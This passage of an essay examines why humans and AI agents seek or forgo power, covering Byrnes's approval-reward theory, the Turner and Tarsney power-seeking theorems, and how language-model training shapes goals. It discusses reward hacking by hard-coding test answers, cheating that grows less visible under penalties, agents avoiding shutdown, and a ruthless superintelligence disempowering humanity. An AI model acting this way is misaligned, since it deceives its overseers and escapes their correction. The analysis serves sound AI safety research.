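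But weakness and fear can't be the whole explanation, because many people have power over somebody that they could use easily and safely. A night nurse could bully a patient with dementia who will have forgotten it by morning. Nobody else is watching, and the nurse may not want the patient's friendship. Some carers do abuse their patients, but presumably most don't, even when they could get away with it.

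People may also stop because they have enough. Suppose a king values his first conquered province at 100, the second at 50, the third at 25, and each later one at half the one before. If he loses the equivalent of 30 in conquering each province, he stops after two. If he loses 5, he stops after five, because a sixth is worth only about 3. If he loses nothing, he never stops. So a ruler who seems content may have stopped only because he would lose too much by conquering more. Leopold was already a king with a large fortune when he went looking for a colony.

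The shortness of life also matters mainly because gaining power can take so much of it. Grace observes that people have goals years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead. Someone who starts with nothing might spend most of her career winning control of a country and have little time left to enjoy it. Alexander the Great avoided this problem because he inherited a kingdom and an army at about twenty, and he invaded the Persian Empire two years later. Nobody has lived for centuries, so we can only guess what people would attempt if they expected to.

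### Scruples

If people hold back because they think harming others is wrong, they should still hold back when nobody can punish them. Thorstad, for example, says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

People whose power is secure can still have moral objections to harming others, but they often decide whom those objections cover. In 1791 Robert Carter III, one of the richest planters in Virginia, signed a deed to free about 500 people he held in slavery, although the law allowed him to keep them and some of his neighbours objected. Very few planters did anything similar. Most of them probably thought it was wrong to harm innocent people, but either did not think this applied to slaves or found some excuse.

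### Byrnes on approval

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and the origins of human motives, thinks a desire for approval restrains most people and is more basic than moral principle. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes (2025) proposes that the brain has an inborn source of pleasure and displeasure that he calls *Approval Reward*. It makes people feel good when their friends, or people they admire, seem to feel good about them, and bad when those people seem to disapprove. Imagining these reactions produces a weaker version of the same feeling. Byrnes guesses that a typical person might imagine them 10,000 times a day, and he thinks we sometimes call the resulting pleasure pride.

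Byrnes thinks this drive makes people seek credit and avoid blame, want others to like and admire them, and follow the norms of their friends and idols. He says thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes uses this drive to explain why people don't always seek power ruthlessly. He thinks roughly 99% of people are proud to follow norms and will go to some trouble to punish people who don't. With so many honest judges, police officers and soldiers, a society has a real chance of catching the dishonest ones. He finds it unsatisfying to explain the restraint by saying that people are just not clever or reflective enough.

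If Byrnes is right, fear of punishment depends partly on other people's concern for approval. A would-be dictator has to fear arrest partly because police officers care what their colleagues and families think of them. Someone who didn't care about approval might therefore still behave well because everyone around him did.

A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that approval could not have started this system, because punishing a liar earns approval only if people already see punishment as a sign of valuing honesty. Byrnes replied that anger comes first. If Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth argues for sushi, Alice may get angry because Beth is spoiling her evening. After seeing many such quarrels, people learn that anger at a behaviour is a sign of disliking it. They can then show anger to impress someone who dislikes the same thing. Byrnes admits that he has not worked out part of the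 first step.

The biology is also conjecture. Byrnes attributes the drive to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, but says that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified them yet. He also says several mechanisms could have produced the behaviour he attributes to one. Whatever the mechanism, most people almost certainly care a great deal about what their friends think. Whether AI systems would have a similar concern is a separate question.

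A man with a relational goal wants his friends to really like him, whereas Approval Reward requires only that he feel liked. Skilful flatterers could give him that feeling every day.

### When disapproval stops hurting

Byrnes lists five circumstances in which other people's disapproval may not bother someone:

- He isn't paying attention to them.
- He notices them but doesn't see them as people.
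- He sees them as enemies.
- He thinks they are unimportant.
- He wrongly believes they are pleased with him.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes gives a very similar list of circumstances in which sympathy fails, and mentions indifference to the suffering of slaves as an example. He thinks people are motivated to bring these circumstances about because noticing that someone is suffering or disapproves of you is unpleasant.

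Power makes it easier to arrange most of the conditions under which people don't sympathize with those they harm. Leopold never had to face a Congolese villager because he never went to the Congo. The Gauls were Caesar's enemies, and Byrnes thinks sympathy reverses towards enemies, so their suffering feels good.

Powerful people can also choose their company, and Byrnes thinks they surround themselves with flunkies because it feels nice. Byrnes considers himself unusually frank, but when he has met famous people he admires, he has felt a strong pull to impress and please them. So even a ruler who threatens nobody may hear very little criticism.

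Some restraint may persist for a while out of habit. Byrnes compares breaking a norm in secret to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. A person can know that the spider can't get out and still feel anxious. In the long run, though, he expects people to break more norms if they are confident they won't be caught.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines a debate between a pessimist and an optimist about whether good behaviour would survive extreme power. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. The pessimist argues that a being powerful enough to lie without risk would have no reason to picture this, and adds that people with unchecked power over others do behave badly in practice.

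The optimist replies that pride doesn't always depend on a real audience. People can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and hardly anyone schemes to make a cartoon character like them. He also thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble through thirty years of great power in Singapore. Byrnes says he went back and forth for a long time on whether the pessimist's worry is a real problem.

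Lee is only modest evidence for the optimist. He had to win elections, so he was not all-powerful, and he was not especially restrained, since his government detained opponents without trial. But he was clearly not another Nero, and his career counts against the idea that many years in power always ruin people.

Wanting approval can encourage conquest as well as restrain it. Roman aristocrats admired generals who won wars, so Caesar's wish for their approval gave him a reason to attack Gaul. Most planters could own slaves without losing their friends' respect. Carter is harder to explain this way because he defied his neighbours, but he had earlier left the established church for the Baptists, so he may have cared more about what Baptists thought. An observer cannot easily tell whether someone is following his conscience or the people he most admires.

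### Who gets power

People who gain great power are not typical. In *6 reasons*, Byrnes mentions a former boss, whom he calls a high-functioning sociopath, who now runs research at a major American university and has held powerful government posts. Suppose 1% of people are ruthless, and a ruthless person is 50 times as likely as anyone else to reach high office. The ruthless share of officeholders is then

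$$\frac{0.01\times50}{0.01\times50+0.99\times1}\approx0.34.$$

About a third of officeholders would be ruthless, so someone who studied only them would have a much too gloomy view of ordinary people. The factor of 50 is invented, and for some routes to power it could be less than one. If Patel is right that power depends on trust, a man everyone knows is cruel may struggle to get followers. He probably has a better chance in a coup than in an election.

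Power may also change the people who get it. A cruel dictator may have been cruel before taking power or become cruel in office. Heirs are somewhat better evidence of what power does to people, because nobody chose them for their ambition. But their upbringing may also affect how they behave, since they usually grow up among people who expect them to rule. Slaveholders who inherited their slaves also grew up among people who thought slavery was normal.

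The choice of examples is also biased. Caesar and Leopold are famous largely for what they did with their power. Most constitutional monarchs, unlike Leopold, never acquired a private colony. People who could have seized power and quietly decided not to are even harder to find in the historical record.

The historical record may also make secure power look more dangerous than it is, because hardly any ruler has been secure. Caesar's own friends stabbed him, for example. Some rulers kill rivals out of fear and might leave them alone if they were secure. But more security for Leopold would not have helped the Congolese, since he was already safe in Belgium and his agents were after rubber.

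### What restraint can show about goals

Imagine that domination would help one group of people get what they want but would not help a second group. Almost nobody in either group has any chance of ruling a country, so suppose 99.9% of the first group and 99.99% of the second never try. If we know only that a woman has never tried, we can tell almost nothing about which group she belongs to, because the two percentages are nearly equal. The groups behave alike because their members lack power, just as Hiero's sincere and insincere courtiers behaved alike because they feared him.

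Suppose people in both groups get a safe and easy chance to rule, and 30% of the first group and 90% of the second turn it down. People in the second group are three times as likely to refuse, so a refusal is evidence about what a person wants. It isn't conclusive, because some people in the first group refuse out of scruples or because their friends would be appalled. Very few people ever get such a chance, so this evidence is rarely available.

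So although people rarely attempt world domination, that is weak evidence that their terminal goals make it useless to them. The nurse's restraint is better evidence about human motives, because she could bully her patient easily and safely. But she could hold back without wanting his love, and bullying him wouldn't stop her from becoming a good pianist. She probably leaves him alone because she cares about him or thinks bullying is wrong, or because she would be ashamed if her friends knew.

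## Which goals make power useful: the formal results

Few people get a safe chance to take power, so we can't learn much from their restraint about whether power would serve their goals. Another approach is to describe goals mathematically and work out which ones an agent could achieve better with more power. Researchers have mostly done this to study artificial agents, but much of the reasoning applies to anyone who chooses the best available means to an end.

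### More options, higher rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models an agent that moves between a finite number of *states*, or complete descriptions of its situation. In each state, the agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state. A *reward function* represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. The agent follows an *optimal policy*, meaning that no other way of choosing actions would bring it more total reward. A discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count toward this total. When γ is close to 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as the reward at the next step.

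Because rewards attach to states, the model fits world-state goals better than it fits a wish for love.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average reward that an agent could get from there, across many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward, after discounting, that an agent with reward function $R$ can expect if it starts in state $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for $s$ itself, which the agent can no longer affect. $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over reward functions, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

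Suppose every state gets a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end has to take that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one, which is worth 2/3 on average. With three states to choose from, the average rises to 3/4.

These figures depend on which reward functions we think are likely. If we are certain that an agent wants to be in the dead end, the dead end gives it the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each reward function with its *relabellings*, which assign the same rewards to different states.

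For example, an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room and settle by the window or the door. It cares only about where it ends up, and its rewards are 5 for being off, 2 for the window and 1 for the door, so it switches itself off. There are six ways to assign these rewards to the three states. Being off gets the 5 in two of these relabellings. In the other four, the window or the door gets the 5, so entering the room is best.

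The general proof uses the same kind of swap. Suppose one state offers a copy of every option another state offers, and perhaps more. Whenever a reward function favours the state with fewer options, swapping the rewards of the matching options produces a reward function that favours the state with more. So at least as many relabellings give more power to the state with more options as give more power to the other state.

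Under further conditions, moving towards more options also tends to be the best choice. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by the ghosts is stuck in a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Turner and colleagues showed that most ways of rewarding the game's states make it best to stay alive, although hardly any of them resemble the real scoring. They concluded that agents that choose optimally would tend to avoid shutdown.

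Even if power means being able to get what one wants, it is not trivial that agents seek it, because the more powerful state can be a detour. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions. A choice between two airports can produce the same numbers. Suppose a large airport has flights to three cities, and a small one nearby has quicker flights to two of them. The large airport gives a traveller more power, but if each city is equally likely to be her favourite, she should use the small one two times out of three.

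These theorems concern power in the general sense, not power over people. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand when or why seeking power disempowers others. Their proofs also require a finite environment and an agent that can fully observe it and never makes a mistake.

### Goals about how things happen

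The value of goals such as proving a theorem oneself or being loved without fear does not depend on states alone. Turner later found that the results change a great deal when value depends on whole histories.

Suppose a machine controls a lamp. On Monday it can cut the lamp's cable or leave it alone. On Tuesday and Wednesday, it presses either a red button or a green one. The lamp shines in the colour of the button pressed that day, but stays dark if the machine has cut the cable. The table shows how many outcomes the machine can bring about in each case. The last column assumes that the machine values no two outcomes equally.

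| What the machine's value attaches to | Possibilities if it cuts the cable | Possibilities if it doesn't | Relabellings that favour keeping the cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp's colour on Wednesday | 1 | 2 | 2 in 3 |
| The lamp's colours on both days | 1 | 4 | 4 in 5 |
| The colours and the buttons it presses | 4 | 4 | 1 in 2 |

If the machine's goal depends on what happens to the lamp over time, more relabellings favour keeping control than if the goal depends only on the end. The difference grows quickly, because each extra day doubles the number of colour sequences a working lamp can show. But the tendency disappears if the goal can also depend on which buttons the machine presses, because the machine can press any sequence of buttons with the cable cut, and some such goals require nothing else.

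So power can still be useful for some goals that concern the past. A wish for love that nobody has forced is largely about what happens in the world, including between other people. A lonely nephew whose uncle threatens a neighbour into befriending him has done nothing wrong himself, but he still lacks a friend. A wish to play the piano well is about one's own actions, so it is closer to the last row of the table.

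Even there, the tie is between all conceivable goals about one's own actions, and most of these are bizarre. Turner observed that the best behaviour for a randomly chosen goal of this kind would look like random twitching. A pianist's goal is much more specific, and it gives her strong reasons to protect her hands and to own a piano. Because of the tie, counting goals cannot predict whether an agent with goals about its own actions will seek power, but power may still be useful to it.

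Steven Byrnes drew a similar distinction in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021). An agent with preferences purely over future states compares plans by what the world will be like once they are finished, or long afterwards. Other preferences can also depend on what happens along the way. In the comments, Byrnes adds that an agent which wants the universe to be a certain way in both the year 3000 and the year 4000 still cares only about future states. He thinks instrumental convergence depends on preferences over future states. This seems not quite right, because in the lamp example a machine that cares about the colours along the way usually has even more reason to keep the cable.

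Byrnes hoped that designers could use other kinds of preferences to keep an AI under human control. The AI would judge each plan partly by whether it leads to, for example, lots of paperclips, and partly by whether it fits the idea that humans remain in control. He compared the idea of humans remaining in control to going to a football game, which people understand as a single thing although it includes actions, surroundings and expectations over several hours. One critic in the discussion objected that the proposal is far too vague to test, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already considered goals over histories without solving the problem. Byrnes answered that he was only rebutting the claim that such an approach could never work, and that he had become somewhat more sceptical of it since writing the post.

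### A larger set of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney dropped the assumption that each state has a reward and that rewards add up over time. His agent can have any ranking of final outcomes. It faces a series of choices and chance events, and each plan it could follow gives it a *lottery*, a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The agent chooses the lottery with the highest *expected utility*, the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

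Tarsney treats power as having a larger set of lotteries to choose from. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some extra ones, no agent of this kind does worse in the first position, and some do better. Survival is usually an example, because a living agent could do nothing and get roughly the lottery it would have got by dying. Free information is another, since an agent can always ignore what it learns.

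Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, had objected that if power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then it is valuable by definition and saying so is uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that his first results are elementary but points out a less obvious consequence. An agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that improves its options in every direction.

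Real choices seldom fit this pattern, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also counts one set of lotteries as larger than another if it contains a relabelled copy of the other, much as Turner and colleagues do. This allows more comparisons, but he proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one an agent with unknown goals will probably choose.

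His proof uses a case like this one. A company will assign a new employee one of ten jobs by drawing a ticket, with one ticket for each job. Before the draw, she can either remove one ticket or add two for a job of her choice.

- If she dreads one job and likes the others equally, removing its ticket guarantees her a job she likes. Adding tickets gives her only an 11/12 chance of one.
- If she wants one job and dislikes the others equally, adding tickets gives her a 1/4 chance of getting it. Removing a ticket gives her only 1/9.

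Neither option gives her more power in a sense that lets us predict her choice, unless we know something about how easily she is pleased. The same is true of a choice between a throne and a private life with good friends.

### Absolute power and love that is free

In Tarsney's framework, the best position for an agent is *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and nearly absolute power is almost as good. An agent with absolute power can choose its favourite outcome, so no lottery could be better.

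How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on what it already has. Suppose success would bring its favourite outcome, worth 1, and failure its worst, worth 0. An agent whose present prospects are worth 0.3 should gamble on absolute power whenever the chance of success is above 30%, while one whose prospects are worth 0.95 needs a chance above 95%. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may therefore predict little about agents in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky, requires people to give up a quiet life, and never brings anything like total control. It would predict more about an agent with superhuman abilities.

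Tarsney adds that absolute power is arguably impossible if we describe outcomes finely enough. For example, perhaps nobody can guarantee the outcome "she freely loves me." The philosopher Alvin Plantinga made a similar argument in the 1970s to explain why an all-powerful and good God might allow evil. He argued that if God caused a woman to choose rightly, she would not be choosing freely. Causing someone to choose freely is therefore logically impossible, and being unable to do it does not make God any less powerful.

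Plantinga assumed that nothing outside a person can cause a free choice, an assumption many philosophers reject. He also thought that God could put people in circumstances where God knew they would freely choose well, if any such circumstances existed. A response is free in a weaker sense than Plantinga's if the person could have withheld it without penalty. A man who knew a woman's tastes perfectly might become so kind and funny that she was almost certain to love him, but she could still safely turn him down. It is disputable whether a response engineered in this way would really be free, but a threat clearly could not produce a free response.

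There may be no absolute power over love, but that alone does not show that someone who wants love should avoid power. Suppose that if a man leaves a woman free, there is a 60% chance she will love him and a 40% chance she will leave. If he dominates her, there is a 95% chance she will act lovingly out of fear and a 5% chance she will escape. Neither option's set of possible outcomes contains the other's, so Tarsney's simplest comparison cannot rank the two options. If the man wants only her love, he should leave her free, since that is the only option in which she might love him.

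Now suppose he can acquire the power to dominate her without having to use it. If having the power doesn't affect her feelings, he can still leave her free and have a 60% chance of love. He has gained an option and lost nothing, so if he maximises expected utility, he has no reason to refuse the power. But if having it would make her afraid of him, his chance of love might fall to 20% even if he never used it. He would then lose the option of a 60% chance, which gives him a reason to refuse the power.

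### Other people's options

An agent can have a great deal of power in Tarsney's sense without taking any from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers. They are so deferential that if any of them suggested something else, the rest would agree, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when people want different things and won't defer to each other, one person can be sure of getting what she wants only if the others cannot stop her, so power becomes at least partly rivalrous.

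The lotteries available to an agent depend on what other people would do, but not on why they would do it. A woman whose friends would gladly drive her to the airport has the same power to get there as a tyrant whose frightened servants would drive him. So an agent with a relational goal can gain power by being liked, and a theorem that such agents seek power would not imply that they seek domination.

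According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad reports Gallow's result that only a few values are convergent if we assume very little about an AI's designers. These are keeping options open, keeping one's present goals and leaving less of the future to chance.

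Gallow's point about lost options is strongest for relational goals. A ruler who kills everyone can never have a friend, and one who dominates everyone still has people to talk to, but none who can respond freely. The point is much weaker for an agent that wants diamonds, because the lost option of having friends is worth nothing to it. Keeping options open can also conflict with leaving less to chance, since free people are harder to predict than prisoners.

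### What relabelling leaves out

Thorstad objects to using Turner and colleagues' theorems as evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, partly because the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. The argument for catastrophe depends on there being agents that would permanently disempower humanity. In the model, an agent that wants to be in the best possible position to save the whales or drink green tea would count as seeking power.

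He also thinks the threat might have an easy solution. In Turner and colleagues' examples, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. Thorstad replaces it with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the set. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting implies that most relabellings favour going there, so we could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. One could object that a clever agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, but that would concede that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

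This objection seems right, and it applies to love and domination too. We could divide the outcome in which a woman freely loves a man into a thousand states by what she says at breakfast, and treat his life as a tyrant as one state. Counting states would then favour leaving her free. If we instead divided his life as a tyrant by the furniture in his palace, counting would favour domination, though nothing about the man would have changed.

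Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on its actual values, not on relabellings of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of relabellings that favour crime but hardly makes him more likely to become a criminal.

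Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They wrote that we do have prior information, since AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they thought this might be hard. Turner later added that most relabellings of a realistic objective are implausible, because designers reward features they can observe, such as eating dots in Pac-Man, and do not assign a separate number to every arrangement of the screen. He also came to think it is a mistake to treat the rewards used in training as a description of the trained system's goals.

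However, Thorstad's analogy assumes that an AI would acquire decent values about as reliably as he did. He argues that even with far from perfect moral learning, a superintelligent system would conclude that it should not disempower humanity. But it might well reach that conclusion and still not care. His objection removes one reason to expect catastrophic power-seeking, but it isn't evidence that an AI would show restraint.

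Relabelling discards information about relational goals. If a man prefers a woman's free love to her frightened obedience, a relabelling that swaps the two gives a man who prefers the obedience. The theorem counts both preferences equally, but the first is presumably far more common among actual suitors. To predict what an agent will do with power, we need to know what it wants and how much.

### A queen, her friends and a canal

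Most agents have several goals, and power may help with some and hinder others. Suppose a queen wants her friends to love her freely and wants a canal across her country, however it gets built. She gives her friends' love, which is a relational goal, a weight of $w$ and the canal, which is a world-state goal, a weight of $1-w$. If $w$ is 0.6, her friends' love matters one and a half times as much to her as the canal.

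She can leave everybody free, dominate everybody, or dominate only strangers and make them dig. The table gives invented chances of success and the resulting value for three weights.

| What she does | Chance of her friends' love | Chance of a canal | Value if $w=0.2$ | Value if $w=0.6$ | Value if $w=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves all free | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Dominates all | 0 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
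| Dominates only strangers | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

Leaving everyone free is better than dominating everyone when

$$0.6w+0.3(1-w)>0.95(1-w),\quad\text{that is, when } w>0.52.$$

So if she cares slightly more about love than about the canal, she should not become a complete tyrant. But leaving everyone free is better than dominating only strangers when

$$0.6w+0.3(1-w)>0.5w+0.95(1-w),\quad\text{that is, when } w>0.87\text{, roughly}.$$

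She leaves the strangers alone only if her friends' love matters to her more than six times as much as the canal. If the weight she puts on love is between 0.52 and 0.87, she prefers leaving everyone free to dominating everyone, but her best choice is to dominate only strangers, as Leopold did. If she cares about love at all, dominating everyone is never her best choice, because she loses nothing by sparing her friends.

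The threshold depends on what she gains and loses by dominating strangers. If domination raises her chance of a canal by $G$ and lowers her chance of love by $L$, she should leave the strangers free when $w$ is greater than $G/(G+L)$. In the example, $G$ is 0.65 and $L$ is only 0.1. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results:

- If her friends are appalled, so that her chance of love falls to 0.2 instead of 0.5, the threshold drops to about 0.62.
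- If they never find out, so that her chance of love stays at 0.6, no weight makes it better to leave the strangers free.
- If free workers would finish the canal with a probability of 0.9, the threshold drops to about 0.33, because force adds so little.
- If her attempt to dominate strangers has a 50% chance of failing, and failure would cost her both the canal and her friends, the threshold also drops to about 0.33.

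A very capable agent would be less likely to fail and might be better at hiding what it did, both of which raise the threshold. But it might also be better at building canals without forcing anyone, which would lower the threshold.

The example assumes that the queen knows these chances, chooses whatever has the highest expected value, and has no scruples about forced labour. It also assumes that she either achieves each goal or doesn't, and that the values of the two goals add together. If a canal meant nothing to her without her friends' love, she would care about the chance of getting both. Assuming that success at one doesn't affect success at the other, that chance is 18% if she leaves everyone free, zero if she dominates everyone, and about 48% if she dominates only strangers. She would therefore leave her friends free but still force strangers to dig.

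The example also assumes that the queen doesn't want the diggers to love her. If she wanted everyone in the country to love her freely, there would be no strangers to dominate, and she would leave everybody free whenever $w$ was above 0.52.

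## What goals AI training produces

The queen's best choice depended on what she wanted and how much. It is hard to find out what an AI system wants, or how much, because developers train the system rather than writing its goals into it directly, and it ends up with whatever tendencies the training produces.

Most of the AI systems people talk to are *large language models*, networks that take in text and produce more text. Developers usually train them in stages, which can overlap. The model first learns to predict human writing. Developers then train it using ratings of its answers, given by people or other models, and on tasks that a computer can mark.

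### Predicting what people write

In the first stage, the model processes a huge amount of text and repeatedly predicts what comes next. Suppose a letter contains the words "I have missed you", and the model has reached "missed". If it gave "you" a probability of 50%, its penalty is $-\ln 0.5$, or about 0.7. If it gave "you" only 5%, the penalty is about 3. The training program then adjusts the network so that similar predictions will get a smaller penalty next time.

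People who write such letters often want love, and a model can predict them better if it captures how that want affects their writing. But training rewards it equally for predicting a blackmail note or a tax form, and it can predict the letter without wanting a reply. In *Orthogonality*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares make the general point that an AI could ace a written exam on ethics without ethics influencing what it does. Similarly, it could know a great deal about friendship without wanting friends.

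Still, a model that predicts well can also act. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes points out that developers can turn a model's prediction of the next word directly into the next word it writes, so a model that predicts what a considerate person would write will write that. Byrnes calls this *imitative learning*. He thinks it explains why present language models are not ruthless, since most of the people they imitate aren't either. However, human writing includes both love letters and the work of conquerors, such as Caesar's account of his war in Gaul.

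### Pleasing the raters

In the second stage, a rater typically sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, called a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score $r$. One common formula for the chance that the rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that the rater will choose A about 73% of the time. The developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores.

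The training score signals a rater's approval. Raters can safely prefer the other answer, so when a rater really likes the one she chooses, she gives her approval freely. But she may also choose an answer because it sounds confident or because she wants to finish work, and the model earns the same reward. A model that wanted to help people, one that wanted their sincere approval and one that only wanted high scores could all give the same answers.

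Sometimes another model does the rating, following principles that people wrote. In that case, there may be no person whose approval the model being trained could win.

### Passing the test

In the third kind of training, a model might write a program and earn a reward if the program passes a set of tests. The reward depends only on the tests recording a pass. If the program is supposed to sort any list of names but the tests use only three lists, the model can write a program that stores the three correct answers and passes without sorting anything. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

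A simplified calculation shows how training can make such cheating common. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task pass 10% of the time, cheating attempts pass 90% of the time, and 1% of attempts at first involve cheating. If each round of training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to how often it passes, the ratio of cheating to honest attempts grows ninefold every round. The share of attempts that involve cheating goes from 1% to 8%, then 45%, then 88%.

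The result depends heavily on the task. If honest attempts pass 80% of the time, the odds of cheating rise by only an eighth in each round. If the task is impossible, only attempts that cheat can pass. Developers also look for cheating and penalise it. This helps if they can recognise it, but if they can't, it may teach the model to cheat less visibly.

The child who played chess for candy had a similar incentive. MacIntyre hoped the child would come to care about chess itself, and perhaps a model can come to care about writing good programs. But tests reward good programming only to the extent that they distinguish it from bad programming.

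### Several goals for every reward

At each stage, goals that power could not fully satisfy would earn the same reward as goals that it could.

| What earns the reward | A goal that force can't fully satisfy | A goal that force could satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human writing | Wanting what many writers want, such as friends | Wanting predictions to come true |
| A high rating | Wanting people's sincere approval | Wanting high scores |
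| A passed test | Wanting to be a good programmer | Wanting the test to record a pass |

An agent that wanted only for its predictions to come true could achieve this by forcing everyone to write the same sentence repeatedly. Nobody expects that exact goal, but it fits the first kind of training as well as the wish for friends does. The trained model might also have no terminal goal, only habits that worked in training.

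Reward doesn't settle which goals a model has, so researchers have to look at what the trained model says and does. Neither is the same as a terminal goal. A waiter may say that the customer always comes first, which is a *stated value*. He may also bring the soup while it is hot, which is behaviour. His terminal goal could be to make his guests happy, or he may do it all for the tips. He would serve the soup hot in either case, so we can't infer his goal from that. We would learn more by watching what he does when he could add a tip to a drunk customer's bill.

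A language model's stated values are even weaker evidence of what it wants than a waiter's are, because its developers train it on what to say. If raters dislike answers in which a model admits to wanting power, the model will learn to stop giving them, whether or not training also changes what it wants.

### Ten thousand strange preferences

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce goals much less tidy than those in the table. They think complex, weird and unintended preferences are the only ones that training makes especially easy to instil. In *Instrumental Convergence*, they describe a superintelligent AI that cares about a hundred, ten thousand or ten million strange things, none of which it could best achieve by leaving people happy, alive and free. Many of these preferences would be open-ended, so more resources would always help the AI satisfy them.

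Such an AI would prefer reliable plans to risky ones. They argue that it would therefore prefer plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions, since each of those decisions could make the plan fail.

This reasoning works badly for relational goals. If a woman invites a neighbour to lunch because she wants a friend, she needs the neighbour to decide whether to come. She may encourage the neighbour to say yes, but she can't get what she wants by leaving the neighbour no choice. An AI with this kind of goal would have to accept that some of its plans will fail because somebody says no.

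But one relational goal among thousands might make little difference. Suppose an AI had ten thousand equally important preferences and only one was for friends. If domination made it lose every friend but helped even slightly with each of the other 9,999, it would satisfy its preferences better overall.

Strange preferences don't have to be open-ended. A man who wants to own exactly nine green buttons has little use for a tenth. But if an AI has thousands of preferences, only a few need to be open-ended for it to want more resources. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a system resembling a language model would plausibly have many preferences about its own internal workings, and that it would need bigger computers to satisfy them fully. So even goals about its own activity could make it want resources that people have.

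They write that the dangerous means are useful for "almost any goal", but explain that a smarter-than-human AI could in principle care deeply about people. In their dialogue between two alien birds, one bird thinks love and friendship could arise in quite a few evolved species, but is less optimistic about a machine because building one is so different from evolution. One of the differences favors a caring AI, though, because AI models learn partly by imitating text written by humans, who already want friends, and no evolving species learned to behave that way.

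### How much of the human survives

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives much more weight to this inheritance. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues that models acquire a vast range of humanlike motivations, or *personas*, from the text they learn to predict. He thinks later training mostly selects among these personas rather than giving the model one new goal. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

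Amodei is answering the argument that because developers train a model on many different tasks, and gaining power helps with most of them, the model learns to seek power in general. He thinks this is a vague argument about incentives that people mistake for proof, and that those who don't build AI systems badly underestimate how often such neat arguments turn out wrong. His company sells these systems, so he benefits if they seem manageable, but he doesn't conclude that they are safe. He expects some models to develop strange, persistent and destructive tendencies. For example, a model might pick up a rebellious streak from science fiction, or a power-hungry personality from the people it has read about.

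A humanlike AI would not necessarily have the human goals that power cannot satisfy. If training selected the persona of a devoted friend, the model might have relational goals. But the persona of someone who enjoys making people submit is just as humanlike, and a model with that persona could get what it wanted by force.

Byrnes agrees that present language models get their good behavior from people, but he doesn't expect this to last. He thinks an AI can get impressive results either by imitating people or by what he calls *consequentialism*, which means wanting certain things to happen and searching for actions that bring them about. In his view, consequentialism makes an AI ruthless unless its designers prevent it, which they don't yet know how to do. Such an AI might start with "it's bad to lie" and end up with "it's bad to get caught lying". If it starts with the idea that it is good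 for people to be happy, it may end up drugging them by force. Byrnes thinks social instincts, such as the concern for approval, keep most humans from reasoning this way.

He then argues that if language models keep relying on imitation, they will never get far beyond what people have written, and someone will eventually build superintelligence by another method. If somebody does get language models far beyond what people have written, he thinks the models will have to rely on consequentialism. Either way, he expects the superintelligence to be ruthless.

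Much of this depends on whether a model could discover a great deal without losing its human character. Byrnes asks readers to imagine sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To build up new science as humanity has, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks this selection would have to be based on results, and that over the centuries it would dilute what the models had learned from people.

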